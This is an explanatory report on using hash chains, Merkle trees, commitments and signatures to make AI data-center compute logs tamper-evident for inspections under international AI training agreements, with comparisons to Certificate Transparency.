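# Cryptographic commitments to compute logs: making AI data-center records hard to rewrite between inspections

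## Why compute records need protection between inspections

A cryptographic commitment to a compute log is a short string of characters that fixes the contents of a data center's activity record without revealing them. Researchers have proposed using such commitments to check compliance with an agreement that limits AI training. The operator, which is the company or state agency that runs the data center, would keep the full records and send the strings at fixed intervals to the inspectorate, the body that checks compliance. Months later, inspectors could ask for particular records and test whether they still match the strings. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out an early and detailed version of the idea for AI chips.

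### Training runs and the limits on them

Developers train a large AI model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, using large amounts of data. This requires specialized processors, called AI chips here, which exchange data with one another much faster than gaming graphics chips do. A large training run uses hundreds or thousands of these chips for weeks or months.

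A run's size is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations). An H100, a widely sold NVIDIA AI chip, performs about 10^15 of them a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day. At that rate, by Shavit's figures, training OpenAI's GPT-3 (3.14 × 10^23 FLOP) would take about 3,640 chip-days, and a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP would keep about 4,030 H100s busy for a year. An agreement could forbid runs above a certain size or require approval for them. It could also set rules on the training data or on the tests a model must pass before wide release.

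The case for international limits on AI rests on risks that cross borders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names easier access to weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control over AI. It argues that states may refuse to restrain themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes US Vice President Vance as saying he did not know whether to support a pause in dangerous AI development, partly because China might not join it.

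### What an inspector finds on arrival

Satellite images can reveal a large data center, and a power meter can show that it is busy, but neither shows what it is computing. Harmful and beneficial models need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data, so somebody has to look inside the data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors.

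Inspectors cannot check every chip. Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere among ten million chips, within 30 days of its end and with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. About 232 inspectors could do that, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency has, but they would check only about one chip in 43 each year. Koopmanschap and Barten already put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, about twice the number Shavit assumed. Stationing inspectors permanently in every facility would help, but it would cost more and keep foreign officials close to the operator's trade secrets all year.

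AI chips retain little evidence of past work. Training changes the weights in a chip's memory at every step, and the next job overwrites them. An inspector who arrives in June can therefore learn what the chips did in March only from data saved in March.

Data centers already keep some records of their computing. Scheduling software records which job ran on which machines, and billing systems count the hours. But these logs are weak evidence against the operator, because the operator's software writes them and the operator's disks store them. Most systems delete old entries to save space, so the operator can plausibly attribute a gap to routine deletion. An administrator can also change a number a week before an inspection, reset the file's modification time, and leave nothing that distinguishes the edited version from an original.

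A compute log made for inspection could hold several kinds of entry:

- jobs, with their start and end times, the number of chips and the chip-hours;
- hashes (short fingerprints, explained below) of the model weights in a chip's memory at random moments;
- hashes of the network traffic into and out of the data center;
- a manifest, in which the operator states which job or file each stretch of hashes belongs to;
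- pointers to the training transcript, meaning the data, settings and intermediate weights that somebody would need to re-run parts of the training.

Every one of these is as easy to edit as a billing record for as long as the only copy sits with the operator.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Take one line of such a log:

`2027-03-04 job=1182 chips=4096 hours=24`

If the chips are H100s running at full speed, this line represents about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, slightly more than GPT-3's training required. An operator with something to hide might want to change the chip count to `chips=409`.

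A hash function turns data of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common standard, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same log line always gives the same hash, but changing its chip count to 409 gives an entirely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a SHA-256 hash.

Simpler checksums don't protect records against deliberate changes. *Network Traffic Hashing*, a set of lab notes from the engineering firm Amodo, shows this with CRC32, a checksum meant for catching accidental errors. In its example, changing a payment record from 1000 to 9000 and altering six filler characters at the end of the line leaves the checksum unchanged.

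A plain hash of the log line would have a different weakness. It would tell the inspectorate too much. Suppose the inspectorate knows the date and the job number, and that the operator has at most 100,000 chips. Only 2.4 million combinations of chips and whole hours remain, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them in seconds and see which one fits. The operator therefore draws a long random number *r*, keeps it secret, and hashes it together with the line *m*:

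*c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The result *c* is a commitment. It is *binding*, meaning the operator cannot feasibly find a different line and random number that also give *c*. It is also *hiding*, meaning *c* is of no practical help in guessing the line as long as *r* stays secret. To open the commitment, the operator hands over *r* and *m*, and the inspectorate repeats the calculation. Shavit hashes snapshots of model weights without a random number. Guessing is much less of a danger there because a large set of weights has far too many possible values to try.

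A digital signature identifies who made the commitment. The operator signs *c* with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. The operator then cannot later deny having made the commitment, and the inspectorate cannot invent one. The inspectorate can sign a dated receipt in return. Neither the commitment nor the signatures show that the log line is accurate, because the operator can commit to a false chip count and sign it.

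### The cycle in five steps

1. Record. While job 1182 runs, something writes down what is happening. It could be the operator's own scheduler, firmware on the chips, or a device on the network cables.

2. Commit and lodge. At the end of each lodging interval, say every hour, the operator's system computes a commitment and delivers it to the inspectorate, which stores it out of the operator's reach. One commitment can cover thousands of entries if a chain or tree of hashes ties them together. Until delivery the operator can still rewrite the entries freely, so the interval sets how long a record stays open to undetectable editing. In one version of Shavit's design, each chip sends its signed hash to a server that the inspectorate trusts, and cannot resume work until the server acknowledges receipt.

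3. Retain. The operator keeps the entries, the random numbers and the supporting data. Cankaya and colleagues set the period at as long as the agreement requires, or as long as the operator wants to be able to demonstrate compliance. Careful storage is in an honest operator's interest, since a single corrupted bit is enough to spoil a match.

4. Challenge. The inspectorate names some of the commitments it holds, and the operator must produce the records behind them. The choice has to come after lodging and has to be unpredictable, or the operator could prepare the chosen records and neglect the rest. In *OVIG* (2026), a blockchain-based scheme for checking training by an outside provider, the random selection takes place only once the provider has finished training and posted its commitments.

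5. Open and evaluate. The inspectorate hashes what it receives and compares the result with the lodged value. A match shows that the record is the one the operator committed to. Evaluation then tests the content, for instance by re-running part of the recorded computation.

The last step does not have to expose the operator's secrets. In the working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the opened data goes into an isolated computing environment inside the operator's facility, and only a verdict in a pre-agreed format comes out. Under the draft's scheme, the operator fails the challenge outright if a record is missing or does not match its hash. If the record matches but the re-run gives a different result, the parties have to investigate, because the cause may be a false description of the job or a technical fault.

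### An operator that cheats only in secret

The scheme assumes a particular kind of opponent. Cryptographers speak of a *covert adversary*: a party that will break the rules if it expects to get away with it, and will otherwise comply. Shavit models the operator this way, and so does the *System overview*, which takes the idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Cheating does not pay when

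*p* × *L* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability of detection, *L* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain. If exposure would cost a state fifty times what it hoped to gain, any detection probability above 2% is enough.

Spot checks work only if the operator cannot rewrite records between inspections. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if an operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of hitting at least one false record, however many records there are in total. A hit exposes the operator only if the false record is recognizable as false once opened and the operator cannot escape by refusing to answer. Shavit therefore treats refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

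The assumption has weak points. A hash mismatch does not reveal its cause, so an operator that can plausibly blame faulty memory has less to fear from detection. But an inspectorate that treated every fault as a violation would also wreck the agreement, so the *System overview* asks the parties to settle in advance how to investigate. The inequality also looks hardest to satisfy where the stakes are highest, because a government that expects a secret training run to bring it a lasting military lead has a very large *G* and may accept odds that would deter a company. Commitments also do nothing to stop a state that has decided to leave the agreement openly.

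### Where such schemes stand in December 2026

No known international agreement in force requires operators to lodge commitments to their compute logs. According to Cankaya and colleagues, current AI laws cover acceptable uses, transparency and testing. At a September summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). In Shenzhen in November, their leaders agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Verification is still at the research stage. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues 2026) examines how far the two countries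 could cooperate on it.

The engineering so far consists of designs and bench tests. Amodo has built a prototype that hashes traffic from a 400-gigabit-per-second link into an append-only log. Cankaya and colleagues have specified a device for the edge of a data center and expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. The field is small but growing. According to Cankaya in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, about 40 people attended a treaty-verification workshop initiated by the Future of Life Institute. More than 100 attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) in May, which covered evidence about AI systems more broadly.

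These tools are not ready for a treaty. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies still had to be built or stress-tested, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the logging and replay of training snapshots as needing research and development. The blogger David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, concluded in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 1, 2026) that if governments agreed on a training pause now, they would probably have to switch data centers off and check compliance by other means, such as inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let them switch the data centers back on. The tools can therefore affect whether governments sign an agreement at all, since its political feasibility can depend on whether it can be verified, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

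### Three questions for the evidence

Suppose inspectors open the commitment for March 4, 2027, and find a line for job 1182 listing 4,096 chips. They need answers to three questions, each requiring a different kind of evidence.

- Was the record changed? Someone may have edited the line after the operator lodged the commitment.
- Was it true? The job may have used 8,000 chips, with the false figure in the log from the first minute.
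- Was it complete? Another job may have run that day, in the same building or in one the inspectorate has never heard of, and left no line in any log.

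## What the mathematics proves about a lodged log

Mathematics can almost completely settle whether somebody edited the line for job 1182 after the log was lodged. The methods come from work in the early 1990s on dating digital documents. Their guarantee depends on the hash function being secure, because anyone who can change a lodged record unnoticed can also break that function.

### Linking each entry to the one before

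Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, took the laboratory notebook as their model. Inventors who may have to prove a date write entries in order on numbered, sewn-in pages and have a notary stamp the book occasionally. A digital file has no sewn pages, but an inventor could deposit a copy of each file with a time-stamping service. The service would see the inventor's secrets, however, and it could lose the copy or certify a false date for a friend.

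Sending a hash instead of the file keeps the file's contents secret. To prevent false dates, Haber and Stornetta had the service include data from the previous client's request in every new certificate. To backdate a file, the service would have to make it consistent with certificates that other clients already hold. The service could otherwise cheat only by fabricating a series of certificates longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check.

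For a compute log, the inspectorate takes the place of the other clients. The operator gives each entry *e*ᵢ a hash that also covers the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

The starting value *h*₀ is a string of zeros. (Some security chips update their internal registers by the same rule.) Each hash depends on every entry so far, so lodging *h*ᵢ commits the operator to all of them.

Real hashes are hard to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy rule that multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the day's chip count, and keeps the last three digits.

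| Entry | Value from the original log | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| March 3, job 1181, 512 chips | 512 | 512 |
| March 4, job 1182, 4,096 chips (edited to 409) | 680 | 993 |
| March 5, job 1183, 1,024 chips | 784 | 975 |
| March 6, job 1184, 2,048 chips | 536 | 873 |

Suppose the operator lodges a value every evening. On March 5, after lodging 512, 680 and 784, it changes the record of job 1182 from 4,096 chips to 409. On March 6, it can lodge either 536, which continues the original chain, or 873, which continues the forged one. The inspectorate cannot tell from the number alone which it has received, so the change raises no alarm that day.

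At the visit, inspectors recompute the chain from the entries in the operator's archive. They get 512 for March 3, which matches the value in their files. For March 4 they get 993, but their files have 680. The value for March 5 doesn't match either. If the operator had lodged a value only on the third day, the inspectors would have only 784 to compare against. They would learn that something in the three days had changed, but not what.

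Inspectors can detect tampering only when they visit, so a commitment gives no protection if the operator knows nobody will check it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) therefore requires that every commitment have some chance of an audit.

The toy rule would not protect a log, because changing the count to 96 chips would give 680 again and all later values would still fit. A real hash function has to make such an edit infeasible to find.

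### Why an unnoticed edit requires a collision

Two different inputs with the same hash form a *collision*. Every hash function has collisions, because there are more possible inputs than hashes. A function is collision-resistant if nobody can find a collision with a feasible amount of computing.

*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) gives the proof for a chain. If an operator has two different lists of the same length that both end in the lodged value, comparing the two chains backwards from the end must reveal a collision. The final hashes are the same, so if the inputs to the last step differ, those inputs are a collision. If the inputs are identical, the last entries match and so do the hashes before them, and the comparison moves back one step. Because the lists differ somewhere, the comparison must reach a step where the hashes match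 but the inputs differ.

Kao's argument has a gap when the two lists differ in length. The comparison can reach the start of the shorter list without finding a collision. In that case the operator has found an input that hashes to the string of zeros used as the starting value. That is also thought infeasible, but it is a different problem from finding a collision. Numbering the entries closes the gap. The last entries of the two lists then have different numbers, so the two final inputs differ but have the same hash, which is a collision. Lodging the number of entries along with the hash also works.

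Kao's proof also requires that different events always produce different strings. If the operator's software writes the chip count and the hours with no separator, 4,096 chips for 24 hours and 40,962 chips for 4 hours both become `409624`. The operator could then open one commitment as either record without breaking the cryptography. A fixed format with labelled fields prevents this, and the random number in a commitment needs a fixed length for the same reason.

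Nobody has proved that SHA-256 is collision-resistant. Cryptographers trust it because they have tried for more than two decades to find a collision and failed. The theorem shows that a log's integrity depends on that one well-studied assumption, provided the operator cannot alter the lodged value. If the operator can alter it, the log is not protected. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) acknowledges this for a log of AI agents' actions, where someone with full control of the machine can change the stored records and recompute all the hashes to match.

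### Checking one entry without the others

A chain is awkward to audit because inspectors have to work through every later entry to check an old one against the latest lodged value. Crosby and Wallach calculate that in a log of 80 million events, this takes an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB. With a billion entries and 32-byte hashes, the average would be 16 GB.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, shortens the job. For four entries, the operator first hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes the pair of pairs:

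*a*₁ = H(0 ‖ *e*₁), and likewise *a*₂, *a*₃ and *a*₄

*b*₁ = H(1 ‖ *a*₁ ‖ *a*₂), *b*₂ = H(1 ‖ *a*₃ ‖ *a*₄)

*R* = H(1 ‖ *b*₁ ‖ *b*₂)

The operator lodges only the root *R*. If inspectors later ask for *e*₂, the operator hands it over with two neighbouring hashes, *a*₁ and *b*₂, which form an *inclusion proof*. The inspectors compute *a*₂ from *e*₂, *b*₁ from *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the root from *b*₁ and *b*₂. If the result equals the lodged *R*, the entry was in the log.

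The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so doubling the log adds one hash. Zhang's log of 10,000 entries needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. A log of about a billion entries (2^30) needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned about 3,100 bytes for any of its 80 million events, in a format that included more than the minimum number of hashes.

The 0 and 1 at the start of the inputs distinguish entries from internal nodes. Without them, an operator could present the 64-byte string *a*₁ ‖ *a*₂ as a log entry, and a two-entry log would have the same root as the four-entry one. Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal (2026), in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*, omit these markers. They argue that a tree with a safely stored root exposes modified, deleted, inserted and replayed entries. To detect deletions, they also rely on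 knowing how many entries each root should cover, which also prevents an operator from passing off the two-entry log as the original.

The nodes of Crosby and Wallach's tree can store figures as well as hashes. In a bank's log, each node could store the largest payment beneath it, and the hashes would cover these figures too. An operator could record chip-hours in the same way, with each node storing the sum of those beneath it. The lodged root would then commit the operator to a total for the month, which inspectors could compare with the building's capacity before examining any job. They would still have to sample entries to catch a wrong sum, and the subtotals in each proof would reveal some information about neighbouring jobs.

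The same device lets the operator delete records by agreement. Clients flag important events, and the operator may later discard the rest while proving that every flagged event is still there. This could help when supporting data is too bulky to keep for the life of a treaty, though the flags are only as reliable as the clients who set them.

### Showing that a later log extends an earlier one

If the operator keeps one growing tree, its root changes with every new entry, so the inspectorate needs assurance that Tuesday's root covers every entry that Monday's did. A *consistency proof* provides this assurance without revealing any entries.

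Crosby and Wallach illustrate this with a log that grows from three entries to seven. The operator sends five hashes: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one each for entries 3 and 4, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entry 7. The inspectorate uses the first two hashes to rebuild the old root and all five to rebuild the new one. If both match the lodged values, the first three entries have not changed. An operator that had replaced entry 2 would have to find a hash collision to match both roots.

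After such a check, the inspectorate can discard the old root, because the new one also commits to every entry the old one covered. The proof stays short even for very long logs. Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for website certificates, relies on proofs of this kind.

An operator could also start a new tree every hour and chain the hourly roots together. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) suggested a similar arrangement, in which a company links its own accounts in a chain and an outside service gathers many companies' results into trees. The chain preserves the exact order of events, and the tree makes single entries quick to check. This combination looks convenient for compute logs because an hourly root never changes once the operator has lodged it.

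### Entries made before a break-in

All of this protects entries the operator has already lodged. *Forward-secure* logging gives some protection to entries still waiting to be lodged. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a scheme for a machine that an attacker may take over and that is only sometimes connected to a trusted one. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee had described the same protection a year earlier, calling it *forward integrity*.

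The two machines begin with a shared secret key *A*₀. For each entry, the logging machine

1. encrypts the entry with a key derived from the current secret *A*ⱼ;
2. extends a hash chain to cover the encrypted entry;
3. uses *A*ⱼ to compute an authentication code, a keyed checksum, on the new end of the chain;
4. computes the next secret as *A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ) and erases *A*ⱼ for good.

An attacker who takes over the machine finds only the current secret. Hash functions cannot be reversed, so the attacker cannot recover earlier secrets or produce valid codes for altered versions of old entries. The trusted machine kept *A*₀ and can derive all the later secrets from it, so it will detect a forgery. It will also detect missing entries when the machines are next in contact, although no cryptographic method can prevent an attacker from deleting them. If the attacker breaks in before step 4, the latest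 entry is unprotected.

An operator that runs the logging machine from the start knows *A*₀, so none of this constrains it. Kelsey later warned that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them (message reproduced in Travis H., 2006, *Interesting bit of a quote*). *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reports the same limit for a newer system that records AI agents' runs.

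Forward security is more useful if the logging device is sealed and the operator does not have its key. If such a device lodges once a week and the operator breaks into it on a Thursday, the entries from Monday to Wednesday are safe even though the inspectorate has not received them yet. Schneier and Kelsey also let several logging machines exchange the current ends of their chains. An operator rewriting one machine's log would then have to deal with traces of it in the others.

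### What lodging proves about time

Bayer and colleagues state two principles for dating a document. Causing an event that depends on the document, and that other people can observe, shows that the document existed before the event. If the document includes something that nobody could have predicted before a given moment, it did not exist until after that moment.

Lodging does the first. If the inspectorate receives a root at 15:00, the entries beneath it existed by 15:00. For the second, the inspectorate can send the operator a fresh random number. Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), include such a number in their proposal for sealed declarations of nuclear sites. In a compute log, the commitment for hour *t* could be

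*c*ₜ = H(*n*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ ‖ *c*ₜ₋₁)

where *n*ₜ is the inspectorate's number, *R*ₜ the root of that hour's tree and *c*ₜ₋₁ the previous commitment. If the inspectorate issues *n*ₜ at 14:59 and has *c*ₜ by 15:00, the operator's system computed the commitment within that minute.

The entries themselves may be much older. Haber and Stornetta point out that if any time can pass between writing a document and stamping it, the stamp shows only that nobody backdated the document. An operator could invent the line for March 4 in February and combine it with the inspectorate's number that day in March. The freshness number therefore adds rather little for a text log, because it rules out only commitments computed in advance. The number would date the recorded activity only if it became part of that activity. Haber and Stornetta's example is a telephone switch that needs linking data from the previous call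 to put through the next one.

### Hourly, daily and monthly lodging

Rewriting is free until a commitment arrives, so a longer interval leaves more computation open to it. For a data center with 100,000 H100s at full speed, the stakes look like this:

| Lodging interval | Commitments per year | Storage per year | Computation within one interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 8,760 | 280 KB | 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
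| Day | 365 | 12 KB | 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Month | 12 | 384 bytes | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |

The chips could complete a training run the size of GPT-3's in an hour. In a month they could complete one about 800 times as large, and the operator could decide afterwards how to describe it.

Even hourly lodging does not stop an operator that plans its false entries in advance. Haber and Stornetta noted that time-stamps are most useful for records that nobody has a reason to falsify at first, such as company papers that turn out to be incriminating years later. An operator planning a secret training run knows from the start which entries have to be false. A short interval still makes lying harder, because the operator has to commit to its cover story piece by piece. During a 30-day run, it would lodge 720 hourly values, and it would have to lodge the first ones before knowing whether a hardware failure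 on day 12 will force a restart or what a power meter will show on day 20. With monthly lodging, it can write the whole story at the end, when it knows all of this.

Storing the commitments costs almost nothing at any of these intervals, but delivering them is harder. Each missed delivery lengthens the open interval, so the parties would have to agree in advance how many late commitments an operator can blame on a network fault. The operator also has to lodge commitments during idle hours, or the schedule would reveal when the chips are busy.

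A state that refuses a permanent data link out of its facility could send the values by courier or telephone. Schneier and Kelsey describe versions of their scheme that work this way, with the hash cut to 20 decimal digits so that a person can read it out. Cutting the hash that short was a compromise in 1998 but would be a mistake now, because an operator could expect to find two logs with the same 20 digits after roughly ten billion tries, which would take a data center moments. Reading out the full 64 characters of a SHA-256 hash takes only a minute or two longer.

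### Why short entries need a secret random number

An inspectorate can guess a short entry from its plain hash, as the line for job 1182 showed. Philippe and colleagues claim that a hash hides its input only if that input is random enough.

Merkle trees make the problem worse, because an inclusion proof contains hashes of neighbouring entries. In the four-entry tree, an operator that opens *e*₂ must hand over *a*₁. If *a*₁ is a plain hash of the line for job 1181, the inspectorate can try every plausible chip count and read an entry it never challenged. Plain hashes of short entries also show which hours had identical contents. The operator should therefore hash each entry with its own random number:

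*a*ᵢ = H(0 ‖ *r*ᵢ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

If *r*ᵢ has 256 random bits, the inspectorate would have to try up to 2^256 values of *r*ᵢ to test even one guess for the chip count. Each entry needs its own random number, because the operator would reveal a shared one the first time it opened an entry. The operator can derive all the *r*ᵢ from one master key with a keyed hash function, so it only has to guard that key. An idle hour also needs an entry with a random number, since the inspectorate could otherwise recognize the root of an empty tree.

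### Hashes over several decades

An arms-control agreement can last for decades, so the operator may have to open a record long after lodging it. By then, somebody may have found an attack that weakens the hash function.

A brute-force search takes about 2^(*n*/2) attempts to find a collision in an *n*-bit hash, and about 2^*n* to find a *preimage*, an input that matches one given hash. For SHA-256, these figures are 2^128 and 2^256. If each of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could compute ten billion hashes a second, together they would need about 50 trillion years to make 2^128 attempts. Larger data centers therefore don't threaten a lodged log, though a mathematical shortcut could.

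In 2017 researchers used such a shortcut to produce two different PDF documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard with 160-bit hashes. Cryptographers had expected this for years, as Philippe and colleagues note, so careful users had time to switch.

Suppose a similar discovery about SHA-256 were made in 2040, when an inspectorate still held a commitment from 2027. Haber and Stornetta wrote that a broken hash function calls all earlier time-stamps into question. Philippe and colleagues say more precisely that past declarations are at risk if the new attack also lets someone find a second input for an existing hash. To exploit an ordinary collision, the operator would have needed both versions of the record before lodging in 2027, so a method that nobody had until 2040 would come too late. But a government with good cryptanalysts might have had the method by 2027 and kept it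 secret. Once a collision attack is public, an inspectorate can therefore no longer be sure that its old commitments were binding when it received them.

The records' format also offers some protection. A colliding pair usually contains stretches of meaningless data, and Haber and Stornetta observe that very few strings of a given length are acceptable English text. A log line with fixed fields has hardly any room for meaningless data, whereas large binary files, such as model weights, have plenty.

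Philippe and colleagues recommend combining hash functions. The simplest way is to compute two hashes of the same record and lodge both. A forger would then need one pair of records that collides under both functions, so the commitment is binding as long as either function is collision-resistant. Each side can contribute a function it trusts, for example SHA-256 for the United States and SM3, the Chinese national standard, for China. However, lodging both hashes reveals any information about the record that either function leaks, which is why Philippe and colleagues refer to more elaborate combinations that preserve several properties at once.

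*Re-commitment* is the other remedy. While the old function is still sound, the operator hashes its archive again with a new one and lodges the result. Haber and Stornetta originally proposed time-stamping only the old certificate, an error that Bayer and colleagues corrected a year later. If the old function later yields collisions, two different records may fit the same old certificate, and a new stamp on the certificate does not show which one is real. The new hash must therefore cover the record and the certificate together. For a compute log, this means the operator must reread every record it has kept, including bulky training data. Rehashing only the inspectorate's short list of commitments is not enough. Any record the operator later opens must match both the old commitment and the new one.

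### Signatures after the results of November and December 2026

Signatures tie a commitment to the operator, but they are more exposed to new attacks than hashes. Most signatures in use rest on number-theory problems that a large quantum computer could solve. A quantum computer would help far less against hashes. For SHA-256, it would reduce the work of finding a preimage from about 2^256 steps to about 2^128.

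The US standards institute NIST has published replacements for the vulnerable schemes, including ML-DSA, a signature scheme built on structured lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some problems on such lattices. The computation it needs grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than researchers had believed possible.

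The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of specialists, assessed the result the same day. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that the algorithm would need vastly more computation against ML-DSA at its standard sizes than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography. But CIRG expects the attack to improve, and advises users to choose the highest security level they can, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in the standards and urged organizations to adopt them faster.

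Another disclosure came on December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but they said that NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected. This is mildly reassuring about hash functions, because one of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, is built entirely from them. But a lodged log depends on collision resistance in a way that SLH-DSA does not.

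If a signature scheme failed in 2035, the contents and order of a compute log would still be protected. Haber and Stornetta note that linking fixes the order of events without any signatures. But it would be harder to prove who had made a commitment. An operator caught by a commitment from 2027 could claim that the inspectorate had forged it, and nobody could refute this from the signature alone.

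Bayer and colleagues propose time-stamping the signature while the scheme is still sound, which shows that it dates from a time when only the real signer could have made it. Philippe and colleagues chain signed commitments together so that each new signature covers the one before. In a dispute between two governments, someone else has to hold a copy of the chain's latest value. Bayer and colleagues suggested publishing such values in newspaper advertisements, which many libraries keep on microfilm. A commitment made with proper random numbers reveals nothing about the log, so an operator could safely publish one every month.

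An operator could also sign with SLH-DSA from the start, so that the security of the whole log would depend only on hash functions. Each signature takes up about 8 KB or more, which is a burden for web traffic, but an operator that signs once an hour would produce only about 69 MB of signatures a year.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

The guarantee for a lodged log depends on four assumptions:

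- the inspectorate received the commitment at time *t* and has kept it unaltered;
- nobody could find collisions in the hash function, or the operator re-committed its records before anybody could;
- the log's format is unambiguous, with numbered entries, random numbers of fixed length, and separate markers for entries and internal nodes;
- the operator opens the commitment when challenged.

Under these assumptions, a record that matches the commitment is the one the operator had fixed by time *t*. An operator that could still choose the record after *t* could choose two different records that match the same commitment, which would give it a collision. If SHA-256 has no hidden weakness, an operator that has computed 2^90 hashes has a chance of about 1 in 10^23 of having found a collision. Computing that many hashes would take all 20.2 million chips nearly two centuries at the speed assumed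 above.

A freshness number also shows that the operator computed the commitment after the inspectorate issued the number. A signature, if its scheme is sound, shows that the commitment came from somebody who held the operator's key. The secret random numbers keep unopened entries confidential. All of this holds even if the operator made up the chip count before lodging.

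## Transparency logs in use and prototypes for AI workloads

Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that identify websites, is the largest working log built on Merkle trees. More than a decade of use has shown how such logs break and how people fail to read them. In 2026 several researchers applied the same techniques to AI systems and measured the overhead.

### How Certificate Transparency works

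When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a statement signed by an organization called a certificate authority that a certain key belongs to that site. Browsers trust many authorities, so a careless or hacked one can endanger sites that never dealt with it. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011 and issued hundreds of false certificates, which prompted the creation of public logs.

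*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies the current version of Certificate Transparency. In this report, "keeper" means an organization that runs a log, as distinct from a data-center operator.

1. An authority sends a new certificate to a log.
2. The keeper returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, the *maximum merge delay*.
3. Within that time, the keeper adds the certificate to a Merkle tree and signs the new root together with the date and the number of entries. The result is a *signed tree head*.
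4. The website presents its certificate with the receipts. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it has receipts from at least two logs.
5. Monitors, which anyone can run, download all the entries, recompute the root and look for certificates that the owner of a site never ordered.

The maximum merge delay resembles the lodging interval of a compute log, because an entry is not yet fixed during either period. The receipt covers this period because anyone who holds one can later demand an inclusion proof, and a keeper that cannot supply it has broken its promise. A cloud customer could hold a similar receipt for each job it ran in a data center. Keepers must also sign fresh tree heads when no new entries have arrived, so a keeper that stops publishing them is visibly at fault.

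Two features of this system have no ready counterpart in a data center. First, browsers give certificate authorities a strong reason to log, since an unlogged certificate is of little use on the web. DigiCert, a large authority, has logged every publicly trusted certificate, even test ones, since June 1, 2026, because Google's Chrome browser now requires it. An unlogged training run, however, works as well as a logged one, unless the chips are designed to stop without a receipt, as in one version of Shavit's design. Second, monitors can read every certificate, while an inspectorate holds only commitments, so volunteers cannot spot suspicious entries.

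### Split views and witnesses

A log's keeper can defeat the audits by maintaining two versions of the log. Laurie and colleagues concede this and conclude that readers must treat each log as a trusted third party. Consistency proofs do not detect the duplication, because each version can be consistent with its own earlier entries.

The same problem arises in a treaty with several parties. Suppose an operator sends state A the root of a log in which job 1182 used 4,096 chips, and sends state B the root of a log in which the same job used 409. When each state's inspectors later ask for the job's entry, they receive one that matches the root they hold. The operator could tailor each version to what that state's satellites and informants can see.

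The two states can expose the fraud by comparing roots. Two different roots signed by the operator for the same hour are evidence that any third state can check. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) makes this point about pairs of signed tree heads. It considers a government that controls a log and shows a false version to one victim, and a country whose whole population sees a false version. The second fraud is exposed as soon as one participating browser reaches a participating server outside the false network.

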